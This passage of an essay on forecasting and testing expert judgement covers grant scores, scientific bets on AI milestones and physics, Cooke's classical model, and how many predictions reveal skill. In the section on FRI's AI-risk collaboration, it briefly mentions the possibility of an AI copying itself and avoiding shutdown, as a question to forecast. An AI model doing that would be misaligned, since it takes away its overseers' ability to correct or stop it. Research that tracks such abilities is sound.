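These correlations can also be expressed in terms of pairs, as in the NLP test. With a correlation of 0.5, the application with the better score would turn out better in about 67% of randomly chosen pairs. With 0.26, this falls to about 58%, even though the panels' judgement is the same, because the agency has already removed most of the easy comparisons.

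Nobody can check the true value of r, because the rejected projects mostly never happened, at least not with that money. Li and Agha's data also contained only funded grants, but some had scores well beyond the 20th percentile, so the data covered a wider range of scores.

The two papers also answer slightly different questions. Li and Agha estimated an average difference, and they had enough grants to detect even a small one. Fang and colleagues asked whether the scores can distinguish between good applications. Citations vary so much between projects with the same score that a reliable average difference of 15% may be of little use for choosing between two proposals.

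Funders can therefore reasonably use panels to reject weak applications, but it is hard to justify treating an application at the 9th percentile as clearly better than one at the 12th. Fang and Casadevall have proposed choosing by lottery among the applications that reviewers consider good enough. Citations, the measure of success here, also partly reflect how popular a subject is, so a panel that favours popular subjects would look better at predicting success than it is.

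### Authors and their own papers

Authors can be poor at predicting how their own papers will do, even though they know the work better than any reviewer. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) surveyed authors at the 2021 NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and reported the results in *How Do Authors' Perceptions of Their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions and Peer-review Decisions?* The median author gave their paper a 70% chance of acceptance, while the conference accepted about 25% of papers.

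These authors could easily have looked up the acceptance rate from previous years. Many surely knew it, just as Kahneman's curriculum expert knew how long other teams had taken. People who had been invited to review for the conference were better calibrated than those who had not, perhaps because they had seen how often reasonable papers get rejected.

The decisions are also hard to predict because they depend partly on chance. In the same year the organisers sent 882 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. If each committee had picked a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5%. The committees therefore agreed more often than they would have by chance, but even an author with perfect judgement of quality would often be wrong about acceptance. This randomness explains why authors can't reliably predict which papers will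 be accepted, but not why they expect nearly three times as many acceptances as there are.

Authors were better at comparing their own papers. Their rankings by scientific contribution disagreed with the committees' decisions about a third of the time, and co-authors' rankings of the same papers disagreed with each other about as often. The head of a laboratory could therefore reasonably ask authors which of their papers is stronger, and estimate the chance of acceptance from the conference's past record.

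## What have bets between researchers shown?

Researchers who submitted papers to NeurIPS lost nothing by being too hopeful about them, but most would have lost money if they had bet on acceptance. A bet also needs a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding who won. Finding a question on which two people disagree is often the hardest part of arranging a bet.

Suppose Ruth and Omar bet on whether someone will prove their conjecture within ten years. Ruth thinks the probability is 10%, and Omar thinks it is 30%. Ruth agrees to pay Omar $80 if someone proves it in that time, and Omar agrees to pay Ruth $20 if nobody does. Each expects to gain $10, since 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = 10 for Ruth and 0.3 × 80 − 0.7 × 20 = 10 for Omar. The bet breaks even at a probability of 20%, so a stranger who sees only the terms can infer that Ruth's probability is below 20% and Omar's is above it, but not by how much.

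*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a bet with the same break-even point of 20%. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US output per person, adjusted for inflation, will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it won't. Only growth above the previous peak counts, so a rebound from a slump can't win the bet. A dollar is probably worth less to people who have just become much richer, so MacAskill's side may need to think the chance of such growth is well above 20% for the bet to be attractive.

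### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who also works on AI alignment, tried to find something to bet on. They had long disagreed about how suddenly AI would become powerful. Christiano expected it to transform the economy over several years before it far surpassed people. Yudkowsky thought it could go from modest effects to overwhelming power very quickly. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

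Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on a bet about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave this a probability of 8%, after looking up past problems and the scores needed for a medal. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. They staked credibility rather than money, but because both gave probabilities, we can work out how much was at stake.

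The likelihood ratio is the probability one person gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other gave. For a gold medal it is 0.16/0.08 = 2. Multiplying the odds before the result by this ratio gives the odds after it. Someone who thought the two men equally likely to have the better model should move from 1:1 to 2:1 in favour of Yudkowsky, or from 50% to about 67%. A ratio of 2 is also called one bit of evidence, and two such results make two bits, or a ratio of 4.

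| Result | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025 | 8% | 16% | 2 for Yudkowsky | 67% for Yudkowsky |
| No gold | 92% | 84% | 1.1 for Christiano | 52% for Christiano |

Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit if no AI had won. This makes the bet a slow way to find out who is right. If the true chance was 16%, Yudkowsky would gain one bit 16% of the time and lose an eighth of a bit otherwise. His average gain would be 0.05 bits, so he would need about twenty such bets to expect to gain one bit. If they had found a question on which one gave 70% and the other 30%, and the true chance was 70%, the first would have gained about half a bit on average.

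An AI won gold at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025. Christiano's rule for settling the bet was to accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, according to Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The rule mattered because OpenAI had arranged its own grading. A reader of Christiano's original post later reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

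### Did the medal test the larger disagreement?

Christiano had written down in advance how a gold medal would change his forecasts. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. These figures also committed him to lowering both probabilities slightly if there was no medal, because his probability before the result should equal the average of his probabilities after it, weighted by the chance of each result. He gave a medal an 8% chance, so if x is his probability of transformative AI by 2040 without one, then 0.25 = 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × x, and x is just under 24%.

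He also listed limits on what the medal could show. He had never worked on automated theorem proving and had almost no trend to extrapolate, and he called the bet "a brute test of a particular intuition". Few people had invested in the field, so a sudden advance there would be weak evidence about crowded and valuable fields, where he expected progress to be smooth.

Christiano at first suggested that a medal should earn Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight in future disputes. A reader thought 1.05 times was more reasonable, because neither man had spent much effort on the question, and Christiano largely agreed. The ratio of 2 is correct for the probabilities they gave, but those probabilities may not have followed closely from their models. If another week of thought had brought them to 11% and 13%, a medal would have raised the weight on Yudkowsky's model only from 50% to 54%.

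Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives a different reason for caution. The US team's coach rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems from 5 (easiest) to 50 (hardest). Five of the 2025 problems were rated 25 or below, and the sixth was rated 50. Different Google systems had already solved a problem rated 30 that spring and one rated 40 the year before. The medal therefore showed better reliability but no clear new ability, and it depended on an unusual set of problems. Only one other year since 2000 had five problems that easy. Christiano had worried about this kind of luck, so he separately forecast a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. The gold-medal systems failed to solve it.

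Epoch AI was comparing the medal with what models could do a few months earlier, but Christiano made his forecast in early 2022, when AI systems could solve only an occasional Olympiad problem. He had written that a silver or bronze medal would not surprise him, and an AI had already reached silver level in 2024, so only the gold went against his forecast. It is harder to say what the medal showed about takeoff. AI systems solved four of the six problems in 2024 and five in 2025, and someone who believes in gradual progress could reasonably say this looks gradual. One reader wrote after the result that he had lost track of which models had led to the disagreement.

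### Two bets that the optimists lost

In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that within 25 years researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness, meaning a small set of neurons whose activity goes with conscious experience. Koch had worked on the problem for years, and he later said new techniques for studying the brain had made him confident. He conceded at a conference in New York in June 2023. By then the techniques had improved a great deal, and researchers had proposed several candidates but hadn't agreed on one.

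The bet had little bearing on Koch and Chalmers's deeper disagreement. Chalmers is known for arguing that even a complete account of the brain would not explain why there is any experience at all, and Koch could have won the bet without answering that argument.

Physicists' bets on supersymmetry were easier to settle. According to this theory, every known kind of particle has an undetected partner. Many theorists expected the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva to produce some of these partners, because fairly light ones would explain why the Higgs boson isn't much heavier. In 2000 a group of physicists in Copenhagen began a bet, for bottles of cognac, on whether anyone would detect a partner. They later extended the deadline to 2016, and that August those who had bet on a detection handed over the cognac. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate, lost $1,000 to the physicist Garrett Lisi on much the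 same question.

The partners may exist but be too heavy for the collider to produce, so how much the failure to find them should change someone's mind depends on how strongly that person expected the collider to succeed. Suppose a physicist gave supersymmetry a 50% chance of being true, and an 80% chance of showing up by 2016 if it was. When it didn't show up, she should have lowered her 50% to 17%. If she had given it only a 30% chance of showing up, she would have lost the same bottle of cognac but should have lowered her 50% only to 41%.

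Koch and the believers in supersymmetry all knew their fields in detail, and all expected a discovery too soon. These cases are too few and too famous to show that specialists usually make this mistake. In the next bet, the specialist expected progress to be slower than it was.

### AI-written mathematics papers

In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt argued online that people were exaggerating what AI could do. Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, proposed a bet on whether, by March 2030, AI would be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the terms. The AI must work without detailed mathematical guidance and may use up to $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt decides whether it has succeeded.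 Litt staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250, which made sense only if he thought the AI had less than a 25% chance of succeeding.

Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes Litt less than a year later saying, "I now expect to lose this bet." He conceded in early August 2026, after OpenAI announced new results on several long-standing problems. No AI-written paper had yet appeared in the *Annals*, and Litt agreed that the condition had not been met, but he expected it to be met very soon. As the judge, he could have refused to concede for years. His concession is therefore good evidence that he changed his mind, though it doesn't establish that an AI had written such a paper.

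Litt's explanation of his mistake, in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, is more informative than the bet's result. In 2025 the models knew more mathematics than any person but did poor research, so he inferred that they lacked certain abilities. Some of these turned out to be much easier to acquire than he expected, so developers solved those barriers directly. Others turned out to be unnecessary, because the models could bypass them by using abilities in which they far exceed people. He had also assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but he found that the models' best work covered only a small part of what mathematicians do. He still thinks the models lack many human skills, but he was wrong to think they needed them all.

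More results followed in October. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) describes 722 manuscripts from an unreleased OpenAI model, which had attempted about 4,000 problems. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich thought one result, on the Riemann hypothesis, would earn a person the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Most of the results took a single prompt each, but this one took more, so a strict judge would want to know whether the other prompts contained mathematical guidance. The model had also produced three manuscripts that were wrong or doubtful enough to withdraw. Even so, Litt's early concession looks sensible.

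An outsider can't calculate a likelihood ratio for this bet, because the terms show only that Litt's probability was below 25% and Besiroglu's was above it. A win for Besiroglu would be one bit of evidence in favour of his forecast over Litt's if their probabilities were 40% and 20%, but more than four bits if they were 90% and 5%. Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet didn't involve money, but it is easier to interpret because they published their probabilities.

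### A search for questions worth betting on

Two people who disagree can also search systematically for the question whose answer would do most to settle their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes such a search, which FRI organised in April and May 2023. FRI called it an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

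The participants debated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Eleven participants, all domain experts, were concerned about this. The other eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read, argued, and proposed questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds as much as possible.

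| | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, before the project | 25% | 0.10% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, after the project | 20% | 0.12% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The two groups' forecasts barely changed, and many of the people who did change theirs gave reasons other than the discussion. They could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

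One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would report that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. To go from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208, which is almost eight bits, or about eight results as strong as the Olympiad medal, all in the same direction.

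The rest of the table shows why a better question was hard to find. Both groups expected AI to exceed people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen afterwards and how fast. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and the concerned group from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. Each group had chosen a different reference class, and nothing that happens by 2030 is likely to show which is better.

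FRI chose the participants for the size of their disagreement about AI, and found the concerned ones through its funder and the effective altruism movement, so they are not a representative sample of people who disagree about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that if one question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, people would probably disagree less already.

### Why rival models agree about the near future

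People usually build their models to fit the same past, so the models tend to give similar forecasts for the next few years. Suppose the use of some technology doubles every year and has reached 0.1% of a possible ceiling. In one model use keeps doubling indefinitely, while in the other it follows an S-shaped curve, with growth slowing as use approaches the ceiling. The two forecasts differ by less than 1% after three years, by 11% after seven, and by a factor of two after ten. If measurements of use can be off by 10%, nobody can tell which model is right for about the first six years.

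Some models also give no forecasts for the intermediate steps. Ruth could bet on whether anyone will publish the step to the general case in the next three years, but Omar can't get a probability for that from his count of solved conjectures.

Bets are also harder to arrange when one side expects the world to end. Yudkowsky thought the world economy was more likely to double within four years in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own. Christiano was willing to bet on it, but Yudkowsky could hardly win until AI was about to take over, when the money would be of little use to him. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

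Researchers who have no single large disagreement to bet on can combine several small ones. Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett took the sceptical side of such a bet in 2022. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they would win if no more than one of a list of milestones occurred by the end of 2025, so one lucky result could not decide the bet. The list included Olympiad gold, a robot that could wash and put away dishes, and much safer self-driving by Tesla. But the milestones weren't independent, because several depended on better language models.

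People can also bet on changes of opinion. FRI's participants said that they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers had changed their minds about AI risk by 2030. A reader of Christiano's post suggested a market on what the price of the Olympiad market would be a few months later, so that traders need not lock up their money for years. These bets resolve sooner, but a whole group can change its mind for a bad reason. Rosenberg and colleagues also suggested looking for unlikely events that would greatly change one side's view. Such events add little to the average value of a question because they seldom happen, but listing them in advance would make it harder to explain one away if it happened.

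In some fields, researchers who disagree can create a testable question by running an experiment. Before Koch conceded his bet, supporters of two leading theories of consciousness had agreed on experiments for which the theories predicted different patterns of brain activity. The results fitted some predictions of each theory and contradicted others. The two sides had found a disagreement they could test in a few years, without waiting for the whole problem to be solved.

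## How can one check who is qualified to bet on a field?

Few researchers have made enough bets to show whether their judgement is any good. Suppose a foundation is deciding whether to fund work on Ruth's conjecture. Ruth says that nobody has a serious idea for the general case. Another specialist, Vera, says that a recent method will probably lead to a proof of it within five years. The programme officer can't follow either argument in detail, but she has to decide whom to believe.

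Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem. The philosopher Alvin Goldman assumed that the novice can't become an expert in time and has no opinions of her own about the subject that she could use to judge between the two. She may still have five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
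- what other experts think of their competence, including their degrees and other credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

The arguments are of limited help, because only a specialist can check most of their steps. The programme officer can still notice whether Vera answers every objection while Ruth leaves Vera's objections unanswered. Goldman thought this was some evidence of greater expertise, but he put much less trust in quick and fluent replies, since people can learn to sound well informed.

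Counting the experts who agree works only if their opinions are partly independent. Suppose Vera would call the new method promising 80% of the time if it were going to work, and 40% of the time if it weren't. Her opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises a 50% chance of success to 67%. A second expert who is equally reliable and reaches the same view independently raises it to 80%. If the second expert is instead a former student who adopts 90% of Vera's opinions, whether or not they are true, his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.9 = 1. The chance stays at 67%, and more students like him wouldn't change it. The programme officer therefore needs to know whether the second expert would have noticed if Vera was wrong.

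Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of reports with drug-company sponsors. Some of that gap could arise because companies pay for studies of the drugs they expect to do well. A bias that a whole field shares, such as an interest in sounding hopeful to funders, is a harder case because asking more people from the same field doesn't remove it.

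Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. He argued that novices can use them even in a field whose claims they can't judge, because a claim can be out of reach now and easy to check later. Only a specialist can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there can look up and see. Someone who keeps getting such things right must know something that the rest of us don't, especially if each question had many possible answers and guessing would rarely work. Once a novice has verified a few experts this way, she can also give some credit to the people they trained or recommend.

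Experts seldom have a track record that an outsider can check. Goldman gives the example of a juror, who can't collect the past predictions of two expert witnesses. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, and expresses doubt that outsiders who try to settle conflicts between experts will reliably end up with better-justified beliefs. That pessimism seems reasonable when the outsider has only arguments and reputations to go on. But a funder has more time than a juror, and can ask for predictions now and check them later.

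### What status predicts

When an expert has no track record, most people rely on reputation. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested reputation as a guide to performance with 123 experts at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, on subjects such as public health, biosecurity and weed ecology. After brief introductions, participants privately rated how well they expected themselves and each other to do on factual questions about their field. They then answered 5 to 10 such questions, discussed the answers, and answered again.

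People in the groups agreed closely about who the best experts were. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them was between 0.68 and 0.94, even in groups where most people had only just met. People with more years of experience also tended to be rated higher. But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy, and none of the correlations between status and error was statistically significant.

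| Workshop | People | Questions | Status and error, before discussion | Status and error, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 24 | 10 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 13 | 8 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 20 | 6 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| 6 | 14 | 8 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

A negative correlation means that people with higher status were closer to the truth, so the results from most of the groups slightly support the usual belief about experts. Across all six groups, with larger groups given more weight, the correlation is about −0.19 in both rounds, just short of statistical significance. The tests were short, and a noisy test makes any real relationship look weaker. Status may well predict accuracy, but too weakly to identify the most accurate person in a group.

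Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to find the accurate people was to test them. They also found an alternative to identifying them, which was to average the group's answers after the discussion. This average was about as good as the best-regarded person's answer, and often much better.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a similar result from a case study in natural resource management with 76 participants. Title, employer and age made no clear difference to performance, but the 54 people who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated than the 22 who had not. Having done some relevant work may therefore matter more than eminence. Among DellaVigna and Pope's forecasters, described earlier, a few past forecasts were likewise a better guide to performance than rank or citations.

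### Cooke's classical model

The best-developed way to test experts is the classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues introduced in the 1980s. Governments and companies have used it for questions such as how fast ice sheets will melt. Hanea and Nane (2021) describe how it works in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*.

1. **Seed questions.** The analysts write questions from the experts' field whose answers they know or will soon learn, but the experts don't. An official report that is due next month is a good source. For each question, the expert gives three numbers, and she should think that the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 95% chance of being below the highest.
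2. **Calibration.** The three numbers create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The analysts compare these expected shares p with the actual shares s over M questions by calculating 2M × Σ s ln(s/p). For a calibrated expert and independent questions, this follows roughly a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value, which is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by bad luck.
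3. **Information.** An expert could be well calibrated by giving enormous ranges, so the analysts also reward narrow ones. The score for one question is Σ p ln(p/r), where r is the share of the question's whole plausible range that each interval covers. They average this over the questions.
4. **Weight.** Each expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information. Experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight. The analysts usually choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score.

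Suppose Clara, Dan and Eve answer ten seed questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Clara's information score is that of someone who typically gives a range of 30–70 with a middle estimate of 50. For Dan the range is 40–60 and for Eve it is 45–55, with the same middle estimate.

| | Below the 5% figure | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% figure | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
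| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | | |
| Clara | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Dan | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.45 |
| Eve | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 |

For Eve, each outer interval contributes 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) = 0.538, and each inner one 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) = −0.162. The four contributions add up to 0.751, and multiplying by 2 × 10 gives 15.0, which has a p-value of about 0.002. This is below the cut-off of 0.05, so she gets no weight, while Clara and Dan get about half each. Dan's narrower ranges make up for his lower calibration score. Eve's ranges were even narrower, but six of the ten true values fell outside them.

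Clara's 0.83 is the highest score possible with ten questions, because a perfect score would require half an answer in some intervals. The difference between her score and Dan's means little. In Hanea and Nane's version of this example, the expert who scored 0.39 gave the same ranges as the one who scored 0.83, but got four middle estimates exactly right. The scoring counts an exact hit as falling below the middle estimate, which made the counts in the two inner intervals uneven and lowered the score. The chi-square distribution is also a rough approximation with only ten questions. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good, without ranking people by how far above it they are.

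Many experts don't reach even that. Hanea and Nane looked at 322 experts from studies before 2006, and 73% scored below 0.05, even though they were answering questions about their own fields.

### Does the weighting work on new questions?

Analysts can always find weights that fit questions they have already scored. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore tested the model on questions not used to set the weights. They used 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. For each study, they calculated weights from 80% of the seed questions, scored the combined forecast on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split.

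In 26 of the 33 studies, the weighted forecast had a higher average product of calibration and information than a simple average of the experts. If weighting made no difference, a result this strong would occur about once in a thousand times. The weighted forecast's score was typically 1.44 times as high, down from 3.36 times when Colson and Cooke used the same questions for weighting and scoring.

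Nearly all of the remaining advantage came from narrower ranges. On new questions, the weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the simple average, but their calibration scores were about three-quarters as high. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the ranges are for. Someone designing a flood barrier may prefer wide ranges that contain the true value to narrow ones that sometimes miss it. The comparison multiplies the two scores, and a different way of combining them could favour the simple average.

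Earlier tests were less favourable. Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights, and predicted the missing answer. Weighting did better in 9 of his 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Later researchers using the same method found a significant advantage for weighting across one set of 28 studies but not across another of 40.

Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to weighting. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. Weighting the experts by how well they predicted the tosses gives them equal weight and a combined forecast of 50%. If we remove one tail, the first expert looks four times as good as the second, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. We then score this forecast on the tail we removed. The same happens whichever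 toss we remove, so a method that correctly gives 50% on the full data scores badly every time. This is a sound objection to the test, though it doesn't show that weighting works.

Cooke has an interest in the outcome, since he developed the model and co-wrote its main defence. Goldman would advise giving his conclusions less weight for that reason. But Cooke and his colleagues published the data from the older studies, and other researchers have used them to criticise him.

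*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analyses the accuracy of single best guesses, using 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Compared with averaging the experts' middle estimates, combining their full ranges with equal weights and taking the middle of the result improved the forecasts by 46%. Weighting the experts by performance as well raised the improvement to 65%. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking people for ranges, which a funder can do without testing anyone.

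The choice of score matters too. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) compares five measures of accuracy, including the chi-square test, on 6,864 estimates from 49 studies, and finds that they behave differently. An analyst who picks the measure after seeing the results can therefore influence which experts rank highest. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, adds that some errors in experts' best guesses are so large that averaging more guesses may not bring the result closer to the truth.

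For Ruth and Vera, the most serious doubt is whether skill on seed questions carries over to the questions of interest, as the classical model assumes. Hanea and Nane warn against assuming this when the tasks differ. In two studies they cite, people who were better at giving ranges for single quantities were, if anything, worse at judging how strongly two quantities were related. Seed questions about how many papers a journal will publish would test whether Ruth knows how uncertain she is, but not whether she is right that the general case is what blocks a proof.

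### How many predictions are enough?

The simplest test of judgement is to count correct answers to yes-or-no questions. Suppose the forecaster is right with probability p on each question, and someone without the skill would be right with probability q. We want at most a 5% chance of passing the unskilled person and an 80% chance of passing the skilled one. The approximate number of independent questions is

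n = [(1.645 × √(q(1 − q)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − q)]²

For comparison with a coin, q is 0.5.

| How often the forecaster is right | Questions needed to tell her from a coin |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 620 |
| 60% | about 150 |
| 70% | about 37 |
| 75% | about 23 |

With 23 questions, the pass mark is 16 correct answers. Someone tossing a coin passes about 5% of the time, and someone who is right 75% of the time passes about 80% of the time. Halving the forecaster's advantage over a coin roughly quadruples the number of questions needed, so small differences in judgement are hard to detect.

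A funder doesn't always need this much evidence. Suppose the programme officer thinks Ruth is equally likely to be a forecaster who is right 75% of the time or one who does no better than chance, and Ruth then gets 8 out of 10 right. A 75% forecaster is 6.4 times as likely to get that result, so the chance that Ruth is one rises from 50% to about 86%. This is enough to prefer her to a stranger if nothing else distinguishes them, but not enough to announce that her results are due to skill.

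In practice the numbers in the table are too low for several reasons.

**Correlated questions.** Whether language models will pass each of five exams depends partly on how capable the models become in general, so a forecaster who is right about one exam tends to be right about the others. This increases the number of questions required. If the questions come in groups of m, and the correlation between being right on any two questions in a group is c, the number required is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)c. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so 23 questions become 69 and 150 become 450.

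A forecaster who chooses her own questions can choose safe ones. If only one in five open problems is solved by its deadline, someone who always says "no" is right 80% of the time. It takes about 370 questions to show that a forecaster who is right 85% of the time is better than this. People can also choose the forecaster after seeing the answers. If 20 people each answer 23 questions by tossing a coin, there is a 61% chance that at least one of them reaches the pass mark. To cut that chance to about 5%, the funder would need a higher pass mark and around 50 questions per person.

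**Unequal difficulty.** Suppose half of the questions are so easy that everyone gets them right, and the other half are so hard that everyone is guessing. Then everyone is right about 75% of the time and nobody has shown any skill. It also isn't fair to compare two people's percentages if one of them answered harder questions. The remedy is to give everyone the same questions. Only the questions they answer differently then help to tell them apart. If Ruth is right 75% of the time and Vera 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 45% of the questions, and Ruth will be right on two-thirds of those. The funder would need about 54 disagreements, or about 120 questions, to be reasonably sure of identifying Ruth as the better forecaster.

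Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers doesn't avoid any of these three problems.

### Testing a list of barriers

Nothing so far tests whether someone knows what stands in the way of progress, which is the judgement that matters most to a funder. No organisation seems to have a standard test for this, but the parts of one already exist. The following procedure combines them to test Ruth's judgement.

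1. **Write the list.** Ruth ranks the barriers by how much solving each one would raise the chance of a proof. Vera and other colleagues add barriers that they think she has missed, so that Ruth doesn't choose all the questions.
2. **Give each barrier a probability and a date.** At least one of the dates should be within two or three years. A large barrier may need smaller steps, each with a date of its own.
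3. **Describe the expected route.** Ruth writes down which methods she expects to work, and what result would convince her that a proof doesn't need this barrier after all.
4. **State the effect on the goal.** For each barrier, she gives her forecast for the conjecture if someone solves it.
5. **Fix the judges.** Three people who aren't on the list of forecasters agree to decide each question on a set date, by a written rule. They shouldn't know who predicted what.
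6. **Collect rival forecasts.** Vera and other colleagues forecast every item on the same list before seeing Ruth's numbers. Omar adds his base rate, which is the same for every item.

Two of Ruth's entries might look like this:

| | Step to the general case | Sharper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of a solution within 3 years | 3% | 50% |
| Chance of a solution within 10 years | 11% | 90% |
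| Expected route | An idea from outside the field | Improvements to a known method |
| Chance of a proof within 10 years, if someone solves this | 90% | 11% |
| She would drop it if | Someone proves a closely related conjecture without it | A proof in a special case gets by with the present estimate |

The programme officer can check on the first day whether Ruth's forecasts are consistent with each other. Ruth thinks a proof needs the general case, so her forecast for the conjecture should be 0.11 × 0.90, or about 10%, and it is. If she had said 30%, she would have to be counting on a route that isn't on her list.

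When the dates arrive, the judges decide whether someone solved each barrier, and the organisers then calculate everyone's Brier scores. Suppose the full list has 20 items and 5 of them are solved within three years. Omar's base rate happened to be exactly right, so he gave each item 25% and scores 0.188. Ruth gave 60% to the five items she thought easiest and 10% to the other fifteen. Three of her five were solved, along with two of the others, so she scores 0.148, which is better than Omar. However, someone who picked five items at random would have included at least three of the solved ones about 7% of the time. Ruth's result on one list is therefore encouraging but not conclusive, and repeating the exercise with a new list every few years would give much stronger evidence.

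The judges also compare the route taken with what Ruth wrote, using verdicts such as "solved directly" and "bypassed" from the earlier section on famous barrier claims. If someone improves the estimate by a method Ruth had called hopeless, Ruth gets credit for her probability but not for her reasons.

The ranking is the hardest part to score because it is a claim about what would follow from solving each barrier, and nobody can observe that until someone solves it. Ruth can make the ranking easier to test by naming, for each barrier, other open problems that solving it should help solve. She might predict that the general case would lead to solutions of at least two out of five related conjectures within two years, and that the sharper estimate would lead to none. If someone improves the estimate and this leads to solutions of three of the five conjectures, her ranking was wrong, even if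 the main conjecture is still open. Her colleagues' rankings provide a comparison, but if everyone ranks the barriers in the same order, the results can't show that Ruth's judgement is better than theirs.

The test can affect the outcomes being forecast. If the foundation pays people to work on the barrier that Ruth ranked first, that barrier becomes more likely to be overcome, and her forecast may look too low for reasons unrelated to her judgement. The organisers should record how much money and effort went into each item. They could also ask for one forecast that assumes the grant and one that doesn't, although only one of them can be checked.

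### What nobody can test within a career

Someone who resolves five independent predictions a year needs almost five years to show that she is right 75% of the time rather than guessing. If she is right 60% of the time, she needs thirty years. By then her field may have changed so much that her early predictions are weak evidence of her present judgement. For example, a mathematician's record from before AI systems could prove theorems may be a poor guide to how well she forecasts now.

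The most important barriers also take the longest to resolve. If the step to the general case really has an 11% chance of being solved every ten years, there is a 63% chance that it will still be unsolved after a forty-year career. Ruth could retire with an excellent record on the smaller items and no result on the claim the foundation cared about most.

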